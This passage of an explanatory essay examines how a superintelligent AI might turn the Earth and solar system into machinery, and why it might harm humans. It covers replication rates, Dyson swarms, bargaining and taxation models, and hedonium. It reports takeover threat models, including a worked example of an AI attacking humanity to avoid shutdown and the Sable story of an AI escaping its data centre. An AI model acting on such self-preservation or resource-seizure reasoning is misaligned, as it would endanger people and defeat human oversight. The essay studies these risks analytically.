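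As long as there is enough energy and the heat can escape, the speed of conversion depends almost entirely on the doubling time. The size of the first machine matters much less. Starting with a billion tonnes of machinery instead of one kilogram is a trillionfold advantage, but it still leaves 42 doublings.

Living things show that fast copying is possible. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites duckweed, which can double its mass in less than 48 hours, and the bacterium *Vibrio natriegens*, which can double in under ten minutes. It argues that industry might eventually grow at similar rates, since factories don't have predators or diseases, and engineers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead. But these organisms make only more of themselves, and from convenient ingredients. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* accepts such cases as proof that physical things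 can double very quickly, but considers the analogy with AI weak evidence on its own.

### Molecular machines

The fastest versions of the conversion story use machines built atom by atom. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, Eric Drexler described *assemblers*, molecular machines that could build things, including copies of themselves, by guiding chemical reactions. He calculated that if one copied itself every 1,000 seconds, its descendants would outweigh the Earth in less than two days. But he added that they would run out of ingredients long before then.

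Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in 2001 that such machines could not work. An assembler would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction, and the fingers, being made of atoms themselves, would be too fat to fit. They would also be too sticky, because an atom would often bond to the finger holding it and not come off. Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers that pick up single atoms. He said his machines would bring reactive molecules together in the right positions, and that cells already build proteins without fingers. In an exchange published in 2003, Smalley answered that cell machinery depends on water and cannot make materials such as steel or silicon chips.

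Smalley's objection rules out one type of assembler, but not necessarily the type Drexler had in mind. Cells support Drexler's case by showing that molecular machines can copy themselves in a warm, wet environment full of nutrients, but they don't show that such machines could do so using dry rock, or build whatever an AI wanted. Drexler later moved away from free-roaming replicators. In 2004, he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing would be more practical in factories that could not escape and operate on their own.

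In a 2000 paper on what would happen if runaway replicators worked, Freitas calculated that they would take about 20 months to consume all life on Earth, at 100 megajoules per kilogram, if they added no more than about 4 °C to global warming. Faster machines would run hotter and so be easier to detect, which would give people time to respond.

The same energy figure rules out Drexler's two days. If replicators doubled every 1,000 seconds, a kilogram of them would grow to between one and two billion tonnes in about 11 hours. They would then give off as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun, while making up less than a trillionth of the Earth's mass. They could not keep doubling at that rate for much longer without overheating. This limit would enormously slow the conversion of a planet, but it would protect the living things on the surface much less, since 20 months is a short time.

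### Robot factories

An AI might not need any new kind of machine, because ordinary factories already make all the parts of ordinary factories. The main thing they cannot make is workers. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculated how fast industry could grow if AI and robots did all the work. He used United States government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to work out the fastest rate at which the whole system could reproduce itself. He found that output could double roughly once a year with the production methods of 2017.

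If every tonne of machinery makes 700 kilograms of new machinery a year, and all of it immediately starts making more, the stock doubles in about a year. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and because there would be nobody to staff new factories. Binder estimates that an automated economy would double every 20 months if it reinvested half its output.

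Building delays slow growth, and they matter more as growth gets faster. In the one-product example, if new machinery takes a year to install, the doubling time rises from 12 months to nearly 19. If the machinery were ten times as productive, the doubling time would be a little over one month without the delay and five and a half months with it. *The AI industrial explosion part 3* includes such delays and estimates that industry could double every four to eight months if it reorganised existing methods around cheap robot labour, for instance by doing without offices and building cheaper machines that wear out sooner. One reader estimated a doubling time of about five weeks for a machine shop shrunk to a fifth of its normal size, since most industrial processes run faster at smaller sizes.

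According to *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, worse ores would slow growth only slightly, even if mining copper or nickel needed two or three times as much equipment. Oil is scarcer, and quadrupling the size of the economy would use up most of what remains. Binder expects that an economy that gave up fossil fuels would double closer to every two years.

All these figures assume that AI can already do every job. *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, a review of economic models, also concludes that growth would rise dramatically if machines could make more machines without human labour. Economists disagree more about how soon that might happen. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) compares production to a chain whose weak links are the tasks AI cannot yet do. Jones argues that growth will not speed up much until AI has taken over the vast majority of those tasks. Binder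 replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, those freed from the other 19 could do it, so output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives a numerical example in which computers take over intellectual work after about 12 years but physical work only after 92, because handling objects needs vastly more computing. The gap depends heavily on the assumption that computing power grows by about 22 per cent a year. If computing power doubled every year, computers would take over physical work less than 27 years from the start.

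Present production is far from Binder's scenario. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that robot production doubles about every three years on average. Manufacturers made only about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, although that number had been doubling every six months. The current supply of precision gears would limit humanoid production to about 500,000 a year. Readers of the industrial explosion series raised a similar worry about the most advanced computer chips, whose supply takes years to increase. The reply was that chips are a small share of the equipment a growing economy needs, but that doesn't settle whether money alone could speed up their production. Binder himself expects total output to take several years to double for the first time after human-level AI arrives.

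The table shows how long 82 doublings would take at these rates if nothing interrupted them.

| Doubling time | Basis | From one kilogram to the Earth's mass |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | *Vibrio natriegens* | 14 hours |
| 2 days | Duckweed | 5 months |
| 5 weeks | Miniature machine shop | 8 years |
| 6 months | Reorganised robot industry | 41 years |
| 1 year | Robot industry with 2017 methods | 82 years |
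| 3 years | Robot production today | 247 years |

The economic estimates describe industry on the Earth's surface, using ores that miners can reach. World steel production is about two billion tonnes a year. It would have to double about 40 times before one year's output equalled all the iron in the planet, and most of that iron lies in the core, beneath 2,900 kilometres of rock. Growth on the surface would reach the limits on sunlight and waste heat after 12 or 13 doublings, so most of the growth would have to happen in space.

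### Mercury in 31 years

The best-known plan for growth in space starts with Mercury, which is small, rich in metal and close to the Sun. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) argued that an advanced civilisation could easily spread between galaxies. They proposed powering this with a *Dyson swarm*, a vast number of separate solar collectors orbiting the Sun, which machines would build out of Mercury.

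The work begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet. Machines mine the surface, throw the material into space with electric launchers and turn it into collectors, which beam more power back to Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg made five assumptions:

- The starting power source is the one-square-kilometre array.
- A third of the sunlight that reaches the collectors arrives at Mercury as usable energy.
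- A tenth of that energy goes into launching material, and the rest goes into processing it or is lost.
- Turning launched material into working collectors takes five years.
- Half of Mercury's material is suitable for collectors.

The plan moves fast because each five-year cycle multiplies the collector area several hundred times. Sunlight at Mercury's distance carries about 9,100 watts per square metre, so the first array supplies 3 billion usable watts, of which 300 million go to the launchers. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes 9 million joules, so the launchers can lift about 34 kilograms a second, or 5 million tonnes in five years. Half of this becomes collectors weighing 3.9 kilograms per square metre, with a total area of nearly 700 square kilometres. Six such cycles are enough to surround the Sun. In Armstrong and Sandberg's simulation, taking Mercury apart took 31 years and 85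 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years.

Mirrors alone could not deliver the power needed at the end, because they cannot make their target hotter than the Sun's surface. The plan avoids this limit by first turning sunlight into electricity or microwaves. Waste heat is a more serious problem. Removing all of Mercury's matter takes 1.8 × 10^30 joules. If that is a tenth of the energy supplied, the other nine tenths come to 1.6 × 10^31 joules. If half of that became heat on Mercury during the last four years, the planet would have to reach about 11,000 kelvin to radiate it away, nearly twice the temperature of the Sun's surface. Even with a tenth as much heat, Mercury would be slightly hotter than the Sun's surface, which would vaporise the mining machines.

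Armstrong and Sandberg mention that cooling the core could be a problem, but their 31-year estimate leaves it out. Better engineering could avoid much of the heat. But even if the machines processed all the material in orbit, the launchers turned only 1 per cent of their energy into heat on the planet and the surface stayed at 1,000 kelvin, taking Mercury apart would take well over a century. The delay would hardly matter to an AI whose plans covered millions of years.

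### What nobody knows how to build

Armstrong and Sandberg call their method *exploratory engineering*, which means working out what known physics would allow future engineers to do. They acknowledge that it is much easier to show that a machine is physically possible than to say when, how or whether anyone could build it. They therefore assume that people will eventually be able to reproduce anything found in nature and automate any task that can be done. They expect self-copying machines and AI within "the next few millennia", which is far less definite than the 31 years.

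"Eternity in Six Hours" gives examples of self-copying machines that differ greatly in how close they are to existing technology. A space probe that Freitas designed in 1980 would have weighed 500 tonnes and taken 500 years to copy itself, but it relied on fairly conservative engineering apart from fusion power and basic AI. The other extreme is a molecular assembler weighing about 4 × 10^-18 kilograms, which the paper describes as having "no engineering pathways". The paper's own plan uses a 30-gram replicator, on the grounds that an acorn weighs about a gram and can build an oak. An acorn shows that a small object can contain the instructions and equipment to build a large one, but nobody knows how to make an artificial equivalent that uses asteroid rock as its raw material.

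The Mercury plan needs less exotic technology. Armstrong and Sandberg think a major government could set up a small mine and launcher there with roughly today's technology, at great expense. But nobody has built an industrial system that copies all its own parts, including the chips, without human help. Binder's calculation assumes, without explaining how, that AI will fill this gap. There is even less evidence that Lloyd's kind of computronium could be built, because nobody can yet control anything close to 10^25 separate nuclei as a computer.

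A superintelligence might find the missing methods much faster than people would. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* describes how AI could improve its own software, design better chips and build more chip factories, with each improvement speeding up the next. It adds that all three must eventually reach physical limits. A superintelligence could design a self-copying factory, but it could not make the Sun brighter or let the Earth shed more heat without getting hotter.

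An AI could do immense damage long before it reached those limits. Human-made objects now weigh about a trillion tonnes. If their mass grew in proportion to energy use until waste heat matched the sunlight the Earth absorbs, they would make up only about a millionth of the planet's mass, but the surface would be too hot for people to live on.

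## Why such an AI might treat humans as obstacles

An AI that wanted to use the Earth's matter and energy could come into conflict with people for four reasons. People could switch it off or build a rival. They use land and energy that it could use for its own goal. Their bodies are made of matter it could use. And its industry could make the planet uninhabitable even if it never set out to harm anyone.

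### People as a threat

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares points out that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another that might be able to compete with the first. He thinks killing everyone would be easier for an AI than monitoring clever opponents trying to evade it.

Suppose an AI estimates that people have a 10 per cent chance of shutting it down if it leaves them alone. It also estimates that an attack on them has a 5 per cent chance of failing, in which case they would destroy it. Attacking raises its chance of survival from 90 to 95 per cent, so it attacks. If the attack had a 20 per cent chance of failing, the AI would be more likely to survive by leaving people alone.

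A much stronger AI would have alternatives to killing people. In a reply to Soares, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated that even a moderately advanced civilisation could cut the chance of serious trouble from humans to well below one in a billion, using less than a trillionth of its resources. Another reader thought an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every living person. It could also stop people from building a rival AI by controlling the world's computers and chip factories, without killing anyone. On this account, people are in most danger from an AI strong enough to win a fight with them but too weak to ignore them. Christiano thinks such an AI might kill a great many people while taking over, for instance by making threats and carrying them out.

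That still falls short of extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people live in many places and circumstances, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why no group would survive or adapt. An AI that seized every chip factory might end the threat while most people were still alive.

### Land, energy and bodies

The energy that people use would greatly increase the supply of an AI that ran on a few data centres, but it would add only about one part in 20 trillion to the supply of an AI that collected the Sun's whole output. An AI would therefore have the most reason to compete for human energy supplies early on. Later it might compete for sunlight itself. Soares points out that if an AI enclosed the Sun, the Earth would freeze even if the AI did nothing directly to the people on it.

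Soares also quotes Yudkowsky's well-known remark that an AI neither hates you nor loves you, "but you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". Taken literally, this gives an AI only a weak reason to kill anyone. Eight billion people weighing 50 kilograms each have a mass of 400 million tonnes, less than 10^-13 of the Earth's mass, and rock, air and seawater contain the same elements in far larger amounts. If the AI burned the bodies for fuel, at about 10 megajoules per kilogram, it would get 4 × 10^18 joules, which is about as much energy as the Earth absorbs from sunlight in half a minute.

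Soares extends the argument to the rest of the biosphere. He recalled from an old calculation that burning a square metre of it gives about ten times the energy that sunlight delivers to a square metre in a day. But averaged over the whole planet, oceans included, living things contain roughly two days' worth of absorbed sunlight. He argues that it doesn't matter how little energy this is compared with the Sun's, because the AI can take both. A completely indifferent AI will burn the biosphere if doing so yields more energy than it uses.

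That is correct, but human bodies would add very little to an AI's resources. Christiano guessed that killing everyone would increase them by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion. Almost any reason to leave people alone would outweigh a gain that small. Yudkowsky's remark is more useful as an explanation of how an AI could kill people without hating them.

### A ruined habitat

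Christiano thinks the by-products of rapid industrial growth, such as waste heat, are a much more plausible danger than a shell around the Sun. The heat could kill people without the AI deciding to kill anyone, and it would reach people who had escaped a war by living somewhere remote.

An AI could keep the Earth fit for people by growing more slowly or moving its industry into space. Christiano guessed that this would delay it by something like a month, not a year. If the AI planned to use its resources for a billion years, a month would be less than a ten-billionth of that time.

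The same delay could be disastrous for an AI with rivals. Suppose two AIs each control industries that double in size every month. If one pauses for a month to protect the Earth, its industry will be half the size of the other's from then on, and it may lose a war. Christiano considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die out after an AI takeover, because each might have to grow fast or seize resources from people to win. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive lead quickly. That AI would then face little pressure to hurry, and it would ruin the Earth only if it was unwilling to accept even a tiny loss for the sake of the people living there.

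### The case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, starts from the claim that people will lose control of superhuman AI by default, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). They think developers who produce an AI by training cannot choose precisely what it will want. The book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 5*, makes two central points about what would follow: humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, and an AI is unlikely to care about them even slightly.

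In another part of the supplement, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the most likely result is an AI that uses up the planet for some goal of its own, killing everyone in the process. They say the book's title doesn't express complete certainty, and compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a brilliant doctor might conceivably save him.

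According to a class summary from Bucknell University, the book also argues that an AI would want automated infrastructure because people could cut off its power. Its goals would be hard to achieve without electricity, so it would have this motive even without a human fear of death. It also would not keep people as pets.

The book illustrates this with a story, retold in The Spectator, about an AI called Sable. Sable escapes from its data centre, raises money and builds a secret laboratory. Eventually it makes tiny machines as strong as diamond, and fusion generators that copy themselves every hour. Solar cells darken the sky and crops fail. Then the oceans boil, and anyone still alive dies. Most of the deaths in the last part of the story come from the loss of habitat. This fits what Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking, that when AIs use the world's resources for their own ends,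 people "tend to die as a side effect".

The hourly copying matters to this story because, at one doubling a year, industry would take more than a decade to heat the planet this much. People would then have time to notice and respond, unless the AI had already taken away their means of doing so. The book's general argument could hold without Sable's generators, but it would depend more on the AI gaining control first.

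### The price of sparing the Earth

A common objection is that the solar system is enormous, so a superintelligence could leave the Earth alone and lose very little. The Earth catches about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. An AI that surrounded the Sun with collectors could leave a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth and capture the rest.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky argues that vast resources would not by themselves lead an AI to spare Earth, even though Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light. He compares the AI to the businessman Bernard Arnault, who had about $170 billion at the time. The same fraction of Arnault's fortune is $77, and he will not send $77 to everyone who would like it. He could easily spend that sum on something he wanted, but his wealth doesn't make him want any particular thing. An AI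 that gave that fraction of its resources to each of a series of randomly chosen goals would run out after about two billion goals, and there are far more possible goals than that.

The objector might ask why any AI would want all the sunlight. Yudkowsky replies that if a company built an AI that escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. This helps explain why developers might keep going until they built a more ambitious AI, but it doesn't show that an ambitious AI must have a goal that makes every bit of sunlight worth taking.

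Yudkowsky's comparison refutes the claim that size alone will protect people. An AI with no concern for the Earth would close the gap that lets sunlight reach it, because the AI gains slightly by doing so. But the AI in the comparison has no concern at all. That assumption is very important, because an AI would lose so little by leaving the gap open that even slight concern might be enough to make it do so.

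### Whether slight concern would be enough

Christiano argues that sparing people would take so few resources that even a faint preference about them would matter more. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people willingly spend far more than that to preserve the environment and to prevent the deaths of strangers they mostly don't care about.

Suppose an AI gives a value of 1 to everything it could do with the Sun's output, and a value of w to human survival. It lets sunlight through to Earth if w is greater than 4.5 × 10^-10, the share of the Sun's output that Earth receives. People would therefore keep their sunlight if w were one billionth but lose it if w were one ten-billionth, though the AI might still keep them alive with less energy. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so all living people need only 800 gigawatts, or about 2 × 10^-15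 of the Sun's output. He uses the figure to show that if an AI did care about people, the solar system would not need to be large for it to keep them alive.

An AI could also have faint preferences that lead it to harm people. It might slightly dislike them, or particularly want to turn the Earth into a data centre. Christiano therefore put the chance that an AI takeover would cause billions of deaths closer to 50 per cent than to 1 or 99 per cent. Another reader first gave a 50 per cent chance that a misaligned AI that took over would kill more than 99 per cent of people, then later lowered it to about 20 per cent. These are personal guesses, and nobody has a reliable way to calculate either probability.

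Soares thinks it is moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something *resembling* humans. He expects it to build an improved imitation of humanity, which he would not count as survival. Yudkowsky and Soares develop this reply in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of the book's supplement. People who want to preserve nature but also care about suffering might remove the parasites that eat animals alive. Similarly, an AI that wanted to preserve people might first edit them to suit its other preferences.

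Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI could interpret "free people getting what they want" in many ways. It might grant every wish without safeguards, including one for the end of humanity. It might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous kind. Or it might hold humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. They offer these as illustrations, not forecasts, because they doubt that an AI would care about people even this much.

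The examples show that an AI's slight concern for humans would not guarantee them a good life. They are weaker evidence that everybody would die, because some people survive in several of them. One of Soares's readers suggested that an AI trained on human culture might learn a much simpler kind of concern, which is respect for the boundaries of beings that already exist. Such an AI would leave humans alone, just as it would leave intelligent octopuses alone, without wanting to create more of either, and it could do so without a correct theory of human happiness.

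Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that humane preferences would survive once an AI began to reflect on its goals and modify itself. This is in tension with the usual claim that an AI would protect its goals from change. But their doubt has some basis, because a mixture of half-formed preferences could be less stable than a single clear objective.

### What trade would pay

People might try to pay for their sunlight instead of relying on the AI to care about them. According to the principle of *comparative advantage*, which the economist David Ricardo made famous, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything.

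Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* argues that people will keep a place in the economy because AI is short of computing power while people are short of time. To illustrate, suppose a machine running an AI can produce 100 circuit designs or sort 50 crates in an hour, while a person can produce one design or sort five crates. Sorting five crates would take the machine six minutes, in which it could make ten designs. If the AI gives a person five designs to sort them instead, it comes out five designs ahead. The person gets five designs for an hour that would otherwise have produced one.

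But the person may not be able to live on the pay. Ten hours of human sorting saves the AI one hour of machine time, so the AI will never pay more for it than a machine-hour is worth. If the machine uses 500 watts and the AI can cheaply build more, a machine-hour costs little more than half a kilowatt-hour of electricity. A human body uses 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day. Even if the AI could turn electricity into food without waste, the most it would pay for those ten hours would cover only about a fifth of the food the worker needs that day.

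If machines were so scarce that an hour on one was worth ten times the electricity it used, the wage could be as high as five kilowatt-hours a day, enough for the worker to live on. So trade might support people only until AI made computing power cheap.

The comparison is even worse for the worker when it includes the land that grows their food. One person's food takes about 2,000 square metres of cropland. Solar panels on that field might supply 60 kilowatts on average, enough to run 120 of the machines day and night. These could sort as many crates as nearly 3,000 people working ten-hour days. Yudkowsky makes the same point about the Earth's sunlight. Comparative advantage assumes that the workers continue to exist, and it gives an AI no reason to feed them rather than use the sunlight itself.

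The EA Forum post *On comparative advantage and AGI* similarly distinguishes who should do a task from how much they get paid. A reply to *AGI will not make labor worthless* mentions that a billion people in Africa already cannot afford a healthy diet. When an animal's work no longer covers the cost of keeping it, its numbers can fall, as those of horses did sharply after the car arrived. Soares notes that the remaining horses are mostly around because people like them.

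Dealing with people also takes time. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* points out that an AI could finish many jobs faster than anyone could explain them to a human worker. In contrast, AI Impacts' *We don’t trade with ants* argues that people underestimate what weaker creatures have to offer. Ants could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, but people can't tell them what to do, whereas an AI could talk to people. However, ants would be useful because they can do things that people cannot, and there might be nothing people can do that a superintelligence with good robots cannot.

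However, people could live on rent if they kept their property. The owner of that field could lease it for solar panels, earn far more than a crate sorter does, and buy food grown elsewhere. Peaceful trade could make people very rich, but the AI would have to pay for land that it might be able to take.

### Taxing people instead of robbing them

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, asks when an AI that gives human welfare no weight would still do better by leaving people something. In his example, the AI needs zinc and people own it. If a government can punish theft at a reasonable cost, the AI buys the zinc. If no government can, but people can move to a rival AI's territory, the local AI takes less so that they will stay.

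Next he supposes that people have nowhere to go. An AI that takes everything leaves them with little reason to produce more. It does better to tax them if:

δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T

S is what the AI gets by taking everything in the first year, s is what it can take in each later year from people who have lost everything, and T is the annual tax. The discount factor δ is how much the AI values a unit of zinc next year compared with a unit now. If S is 100, s is 20 and T is 40, the AI chooses taxation when δ is at least 0.75. If δ is 0.95, taxing people forever is worth 800 units and robbing them 480. Thompson therefore warns that training AIs to be short-sighted, which some researchers favour as a safety measure, could make a powerful AI more likely to plunder.

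Even an AI with only one chance to steal might hold back, because people could produce just enough to live on, leaving little to take. To get more, the AI would have to pay them in advance. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is impatient.

Thompson's conclusion assumes that human production is worth more to the AI than whatever could replace it. Suppose the AI could remove the people after robbing them and get 60 units a year from its own machines on the same land. With a discount factor δ of 0.95, that plan is worth 1,240 units, while taxation is worth 800. In this case patience makes the AI more dangerous to people, because it is willing to invest in replacing them. Thompson defends his assumption by appealing to comparative advantage, but comparative advantage doesn't account for the value of the workers'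 land.

He also considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them through pollution. He suggests that people might pay it to stop, and that they would try harder to find a way to pay if the damage were greater. But this would work only if they had something the AI wanted, and a self-sufficient AI might want nothing they could offer.

### Bargains and broken promises

People might still be able to avoid a fight by offering the AI a deal. Suppose they and the AI both claim the same 100 units of resources. The AI has a 90 per cent chance of winning a war, the winner takes everything, and each side loses five units by fighting. On average, a war would leave the AI with 85 units and people with five. Any agreement that gives the AI between 85 and 95 units, and people the rest, is better for both sides than fighting.

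The human share shrinks as the AI becomes stronger. If the AI has a 99.9999 per cent chance of winning a war and would lose only 0.001 units by fighting, it should concede no more than 0.0011 units. That share is still about 24,000 times the fraction of sunlight that reaches the Earth. An AI with even a slight fear of losing something in a war might therefore agree to spare the Earth. It would have no such reason if it could win with practically no losses or risk.

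Both sides would also have to keep the agreement. Suppose people accept ten units when the AI has a 90 per cent chance of winning, and a year later its chance is 99.9999 per cent. The AI could then gain by demanding nearly all of the ten units back. People who foresee this may decide to fight while they still can. The AI faces a similar risk if people promise not to switch it off but could build a stronger rival next year. Each side might attack early because it fears what the other would do later, even though both would prefer a lasting peace.

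Giving AIs legal rights could make promises between them and humans easier to trust. If an AI could own property, sign contracts and sue people who broke them, it would have something to lose by starting a war and less to fear from keeping the peace. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill recommends paying AIs for their work and building institutions that let people make credible contracts with them. He also recommends training AIs to be very risk averse. For example, an AI whose score was the square root of its resources would prefer five units for certain (a score of 2.24) to a 20 per cent chance of 100 units (an expected score of 2). An AI that maximised its expected resources would take the gamble.

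Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes giving AIs some of the things they want when these take few resources to provide, such as a high score for their work. But Redwood Research warns that this will not work indefinitely, because AIs with such preferences might still take control once they are vastly more powerful than humanity.

Legal rights similarly protect people from an AI only while somebody can enforce court judgments against it. Even then, an AI with property rights could use its earnings to buy up land and energy without breaking a contract, and people who owned neither might be unable to afford food.

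## Hedonium: matter arranged to produce pleasure

An AI that maximised pleasure would have the same reasons as a paperclip maximiser to take land and energy from people, but it would make hedonium instead of paperclips. The researcher Carl Shulman introduced the word in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012), a post on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium. He defined hedonium as computronium optimised to produce the most pleasure per unit of energy, and *dolorium* as computronium optimised to produce the most pain. If the hardware were general enough, changing the program could turn one into the other.

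Some writers use "utilitronium" as a synonym for hedonium. Others, according to the EA Forum's *Hedonium*, use it for matter arranged to produce whatever is ultimately valuable under a given theory. A preference utilitarian thinks that what matters is whether desires are satisfied, so for them utilitronium might consist of minds with very simple, easily satisfied desires, whether or not those minds feel pleasure.

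The discussion forum LessWrong hosts an encyclopedia entry that also calls hedonium "orgasmium" and describes it as a uniform substance with limited consciousness in a constant state of supreme bliss. Shulman's definition requires only that no other arrangement produce more pleasure from the same energy, so the substance doesn't have to be uniform or the bliss supreme.

Hedonium also differs from a large population of happy people. In another post on Reflective Disequilibrium (2012), Shulman imagined a civilisation, the Eudaimonians, that fills star systems with people leading rich, happy lives. A reader pointed out that such lives are not hedonium, and are probably harder to specify and much less efficient. Artificial people could still be far more efficient than biological ones. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) discusses digital minds that could get a lot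 of well-being from few resources. These minds would be individuals with strong claims to resources and influence, which a block of hedonium might not be.

### Shulman's calculation

Shulman wanted to estimate how much pleasure, minus pain, would result if civilisations colonised the galaxy. His answer was roughly:

net pleasure = (hedonium × H) − (dolorium × D)

The amount of hedonium or dolorium can be measured by the energy used to run it. H is the pleasure hedonium produces per joule, and D is the pain dolorium produces per joule. The formula leaves out humans, animals and computers built for other purposes because Shulman thought they would make a negligible difference.

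Eight billion human brains, at about 20 watts each, use 160 billion watts. A civilisation that used one billionth of the Sun's output to run hedonium would supply it with more than two million times as much power, and hedonium would also produce more pleasure per joule than brains do. Other stars could supply far more power, since the galaxy has at least 100 billion of them.

Whether pleasure outweighs pain depends on H and D as well as on how much hedonium and dolorium anyone makes. Suppose civilisations spend 2 per cent of their energy on hedonium and 1 per cent on dolorium. Every 100 joules then adds one unit of net pleasure if H and D are both 1, but subtracts one unit if H is 1 and D is 3. Shulman expected H and D to be equal. A hedonistic utilitarian could then be optimistic if people were even weakly benevolent, since few would want to make dolorium and some would want to make hedonium.

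One reader doubted that there would be much of either, because civilisations that spent energy on pleasure would lose out to rivals that spent everything on expanding. Shulman answers this objection in his post on the Eudaimonians, who could expand at nearly full speed and make happy lives only after the frontier had moved on. He guessed that the extra instructions their probes would have to carry might slow them by one part in a trillion. They would then be a hundredth of a light year behind after their rivals had travelled ten billion light years. This assumes that they could defend what they had settled and that their goals would not change on the way.

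The same reader raised a harder problem. If a powerful group badly wanted pleasure to exist, its rivals could demand resources from it by threatening to make dolorium. The threat wouldn't work on groups that didn't care about pleasure or pain, so the galaxies with the most hedonium might also have the most dolorium. Another commenter asked whether promises of intense pleasure might be just as common as threats of torture. Neither could settle the question, and the calculation depends on the answer.

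### Whether pain and pleasure cost the same

For humans, pain seems stronger than pleasure. Reducing Suffering's *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?* observes that most of us would not accept torture in exchange for any happy event of the same length. Shulman's explanation is that an animal that dies loses all its future offspring, while one that mates gains at most a few, so evolution made deadly injuries more painful than sex is pleasurable.

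Shulman argued that this reason would not apply to a designed mind. In an animal, pleasure and pain steer behaviour, and evolution sets their strength accordingly. In hedonium, the designer makes pleasure as strong as possible. Pain and pleasure seem to need similar things, such as connections to memory, decision-making and conscious reflection. He saw no reason to expect one to need more energy than the other, so he assumed by default that H = D.

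Even for humans, the claim that negative things have stronger effects than positive ones is open to dispute. Psychologists call this principle the *negativity bias*, and Corns (2018) argues in *Rethinking the Negativity Bias* that they should reject it. If she is right, Shulman has less evidence to explain away, though equal effects in humans wouldn't show that optimised pleasure and pain use equal amounts of energy.

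The writer Gwern offered an objection that didn't rely on evolution. Far more arrangements of matter are deadly to an organism than healthy, so if pleasure accompanies order and pain accompanies disorder, pleasure should take more energy to create and maintain than pain. The reply under the post was that evolution attached pain to damage because this helped animals survive. A designer wouldn't have to do the same, so a computer in perfect working order could run a program that suffers.

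Gwern then asked whether the minds under discussion were connected to the outside world. If a mind feels pleasure only when it correctly believes that the world is going well, someone has to make the world go well, which takes a lot of energy. This is a good point about minds that enjoy real achievements, but it doesn't seem to apply to hedonium, because its maker has no reason to make its pleasure depend on anything outside it.

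In a reply to Shulman, Knutsson (2017) raised the more basic objection that nobody has said what a unit of pleasure or pain is. He asked readers to imagine a dispute over whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient. We could call a unit of fear a "fearon" and a unit of pride a "pridon", but we still would not know how many joules each one takes. It might not even make sense to compare them.

One academic proposal measures pleasure by counting *just noticeable differences*, the smallest changes in pleasure that a subject can detect. Suppose a person can detect 100 steps between feeling nothing and feeling ecstatic, and an engineer builds a mind that never gets beyond mild contentment but can detect 1,000 steps up to that point. By this measure, the contented mind feels ten times as much pleasure as the ecstatic person. Knutsson writes that such a mind may strike some of us as having, in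 a sense, cheated. The measure would give an engineer a definite target, but aiming for it might not produce the pleasure that matters morally.

Shulman suggested using people's choices and the number of neurons involved as data, and thought these supported H = D. Knutsson questions how they could, since existing choices come from humans and other animals, whose pains and pleasures evolution has shaped, and counting neurons requires knowing which pleasure is the same size as which pain. He also notes that H and D leave out the cost of developing the hardware and software. Dolorium might be easier to invent even if it were no cheaper to run.

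Knutsson's objection is damaging because not knowing how H and D compare is different from knowing that they are equal. Suppose there are equal amounts of hedonium and dolorium, and that either one could be ten times as efficient as the other, with equal probability. If we choose units in which hedonium always produces 1 per joule, dolorium produces either 0.1 or 10, an average of 5.05, so we should expect more pain than pleasure. If we instead choose units in which dolorium always produces 1, hedonium averages 5.05, and we should expect more pleasure than pain. We could know which calculation to trust only if we had a unit that applied to both and was fixed in advance.

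Magnus Vinding argues in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics* that Shulman assumes symmetry without giving the defence it needs. Some Epicurean philosophers hold that the complete absence of pain is the greatest possible pleasure. If so, H would be zero on a scale where an undisturbed mind scores zero, and the calculation would have only a negative term. Vinding also expects that future minds in a competitive world might suffer intensely because pain motivates them well. Shulman's calculation leaves out such pain because it comes from minds doing useful work. That omission is reasonable only if somebody makes a great deal of hedonium or dolorium.

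Shulman's evolutionary argument shows that the balance of pain and pleasure in animals is a poor guide to what a designer could build. This removes one reason to expect D to be larger than H, but it isn't a reason to expect them to be equal.

### What hedonium might contain

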